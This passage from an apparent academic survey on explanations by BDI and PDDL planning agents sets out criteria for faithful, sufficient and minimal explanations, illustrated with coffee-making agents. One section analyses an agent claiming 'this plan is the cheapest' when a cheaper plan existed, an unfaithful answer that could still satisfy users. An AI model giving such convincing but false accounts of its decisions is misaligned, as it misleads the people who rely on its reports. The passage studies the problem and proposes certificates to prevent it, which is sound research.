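- *Faithful:* every factor in *E* agrees with *R* and, according to *M*, contributed to *x*.
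- *Sufficient:* from *H* and *E* together, it follows that the agent does *x* and not *f*.
- *Minimal:* *E* is no longer sufficient if we remove any factor.

If *H* contains a mistake that *E* contradicts, *E* has to replace it, as in model reconciliation. Otherwise *H* and *E* together would be inconsistent, and in classical logic anything follows from an inconsistency.

The table gives the items on the list for each kind of agent. Most entries summarise what published methods require or provide, and those marked † are proposals.

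| What to specify | BDI agent | PDDL planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent model | Operational semantics, plan library, selection rule and any preferences | Planning model with its cost measure; the planner, and whether it guarantees an optimal plan |
| Record | Time-stamped beliefs, events, applicable plans, selections and failures; where each goal came from, or that it was an initial goal | The model and plan for each round of planning; what happened during execution and why the agent replanned; who set the goal; the search, if the planner is not optimal † |
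| Permitted explananda | Actions, subgoals, changes of belief and the adoption of goals | Actions in the plan, their order and timing, the whole plan, or the lack of one |
| Permitted foils | Alternatives in the plan library at that time; for any others, the answer that the agent has no such plan | Any restriction on plans that the model's vocabulary can express |
| Relevance | Goals above the action, conditions that held or failed, preferences and earlier failures | Causal links, and differences in validity or cost; search steps, if the planner is not optimal † |
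| Explainee's model | What the person believes about the library and about past events | The planning model as the person understands it, and how well they can plan |
| Faithfulness | The selection rule used each factor; the explanation marks unknown action effects as unknown † | The explanation gives cost as the reason only if the planner used it to choose † |
| Sufficiency | The factors and the selection rule together lead to this plan and not the foil † | The person can verify that the foil lacks the required property or is no better |
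| Minimality | No factor that the person already knows or does not need † | The fewest corrections to the person's model |

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* represents a robot by its possible states, beliefs, goals and plan library. These four components do not determine which plan the robot follows when two are applicable, so a formal account also has to specify the rule for choosing between them.

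For planning, Krarup and colleagues include the measure of plan quality, by default the plan's duration, in the problem. The choice of measure affects what the agent can explain. If the coffee agent minimised the number of actions, the plans with its own card, a colleague's card and the shop would tie at three actions each, and the agent could not use the measure to explain why it chose its own card.

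Krarup and colleagues also represent a planner's ability as a partial function from models to plans, which gives no result for some models. The result depends on the planner's search strategy and on the time and memory available. The record therefore has to distinguish a failure to find a plan from a proof that no plan exists.

BDI agents have a similar problem with unknown action effects. In the published AgentSpeaX example, the entry for the cleaning robot's action `next(slot)` has empty lists of preconditions and effects, although the action presumably moves the robot. An empty list of effects could mean that the action has none or that nobody recorded them. An explainer must be able to distinguish the two, because it treats a precondition differently if an earlier action brought it about.

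The explainee's model may have to include the person's role and how quickly they need an answer, as well as beliefs about the task, because the right explanation can depend on both, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*.

### Two agents that behave identically

An invented example shows why the list has to include the agent model. Two BDI agents, A and B, have the coffee library, except that B has no plan for borrowing a card:

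```
Agent A
+!getStaffCard : ownCard            <- getOwnCard.
+!getStaffCard : colleagueAvailable <- getOthersCard.

Agent B
+!getStaffCard : ownCard            <- getOwnCard.
```

A and B each have their own card and prefer the kitchen to the shop, and A also prefers its own card to a colleague's. Both therefore fetch their own card, walk to the kitchen and make coffee. If someone asks why they did not use a colleague's card, A should answer that it had its own and preferred it, while B should answer that it has no plan for borrowing one.

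A program that received only the sequence of actions would have to give the same explanation for both agents, so it would be wrong about at least one. The wrong explanation could mislead the person about future behaviour. If they thought that B merely preferred its own card, they would expect it to borrow one when its own was missing, but B would fail to get a card and would go to the shop instead.

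In this case, we could tell the agents apart by hiding their cards. But a third agent, C, could have the same library as A and always select the first applicable plan. If the plan for its own card were listed first, C would use the same card as A in every situation. A's explanation should cite its preference, while C's should cite the order of its plans.

The difference between A and C matters to someone who wants the agent to borrow cards, because they would have to change A's preferences but reorder C's plans. Čyras and colleagues call explanations that help a person change the outcome "actionable", and find that symbolic systems do not often provide them yet. The general rule in AgentSpeaX would hide this difference by allowing plan order to count as a kind of preference, although the version for Jason distinguishes the two. A formal account therefore has to specify what counts as a preference.

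### When "because it is cheapest" is false

Consider again the planner that guarantees only a valid plan and returned the one with the colleague's card, at cost 5. If someone asks why the agent did not use its own card, it could give several answers:

| Answer | Is it true? | Would it explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| This plan is the cheapest. | No, the agent's own card would have given a plan of cost 4. | Yes, if it were true and the planner chose by cost |
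| The kitchen machine needs a card. | Yes | No, because either card would work |
| This plan is cheaper than going to the shop. | Yes | No, because the question was about the agent's own card |
| The search found this plan first and stopped. | Only the record of the search can confirm this. | Yes |

The first answer is sufficient but not faithful. It would convince someone who did not know the costs, so it might score well on a test that measured only whether people were satisfied. Requiring a certificate would prevent this, because a plan of cost 4 exists and so nobody could produce a valid certificate that every plan costs at least 5.

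Under Chakraborti and colleagues' general form, with the more useful reading of "yield", no explanation exists for this plan. The required property is validity, but the plan with the agent's own card is also valid, and it is better, so neither of the two conditions holds. This is the right result if an explanation is supposed to justify the plan. But a programmer may still want to know why the planner returned it. A formal account therefore has to specify whether it aims to justify a plan or to explain how the planner arrived at it.

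The scoresheet's question about reliability needs the same distinction. An answer from model restriction would come directly from the component that made the decision, but it would describe a new search rather than the original one.

### "Why your own card?"

We can now apply the whole list to the original question. Both agents fetched their own card, the planner guarantees an optimal plan, and the person asks why they did not use a colleague's:

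| What to specify | BDI coffee agent | PDDL coffee agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent model | The coffee library, and a rule that selects the preferred applicable plan | The coffee planning model, and an optimal planner |
| Record | Both card plans were applicable, and the agent's preference decided between them | The model the agent used, and the plan of cost 4 |
| Explanandum | The action `getOwnCard` | `getOwnCard` as a step in the plan |
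| Foil | `getOthersCard` | Every plan that contains `getOthersCard` |
| Relevant factors | Conditions and preferences for the choice at `getStaffCard` | The lowest cost with and without the foil |
| Explainee's model | The person knows that the machine needs a card and that a colleague's was available | The same, but the person does not know the costs |
| Answer | "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's." | "Borrowing a card would have raised the cost from 4 to 5." |

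The planning agent's answer meets all three standards. It is faithful because an optimal planner rejects the card that costs more, regardless of the order in which it searches. If the person did not know that the machine needs a card, the agent would also have to mention that precondition for its answer to be sufficient.

The BDI agent's answer is the two-factor explanation from Winikoff's rules. It is faithful because the agent's preference decided the choice, and it is sufficient if the person knows that the agent follows its preferences. Whether it is minimal depends on what the person saw. Someone who watched the agent take its own card already knows that it had a card, so the preference alone would be enough.

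If the person asks only "why your own card?", both agents have to establish more. Winikoff's rules give the BDI agent all six factors of the full explanation. The planning agent's foils are now all other plans, so it has to establish that none of them costs less than 4, which would require a certificate like the one above.
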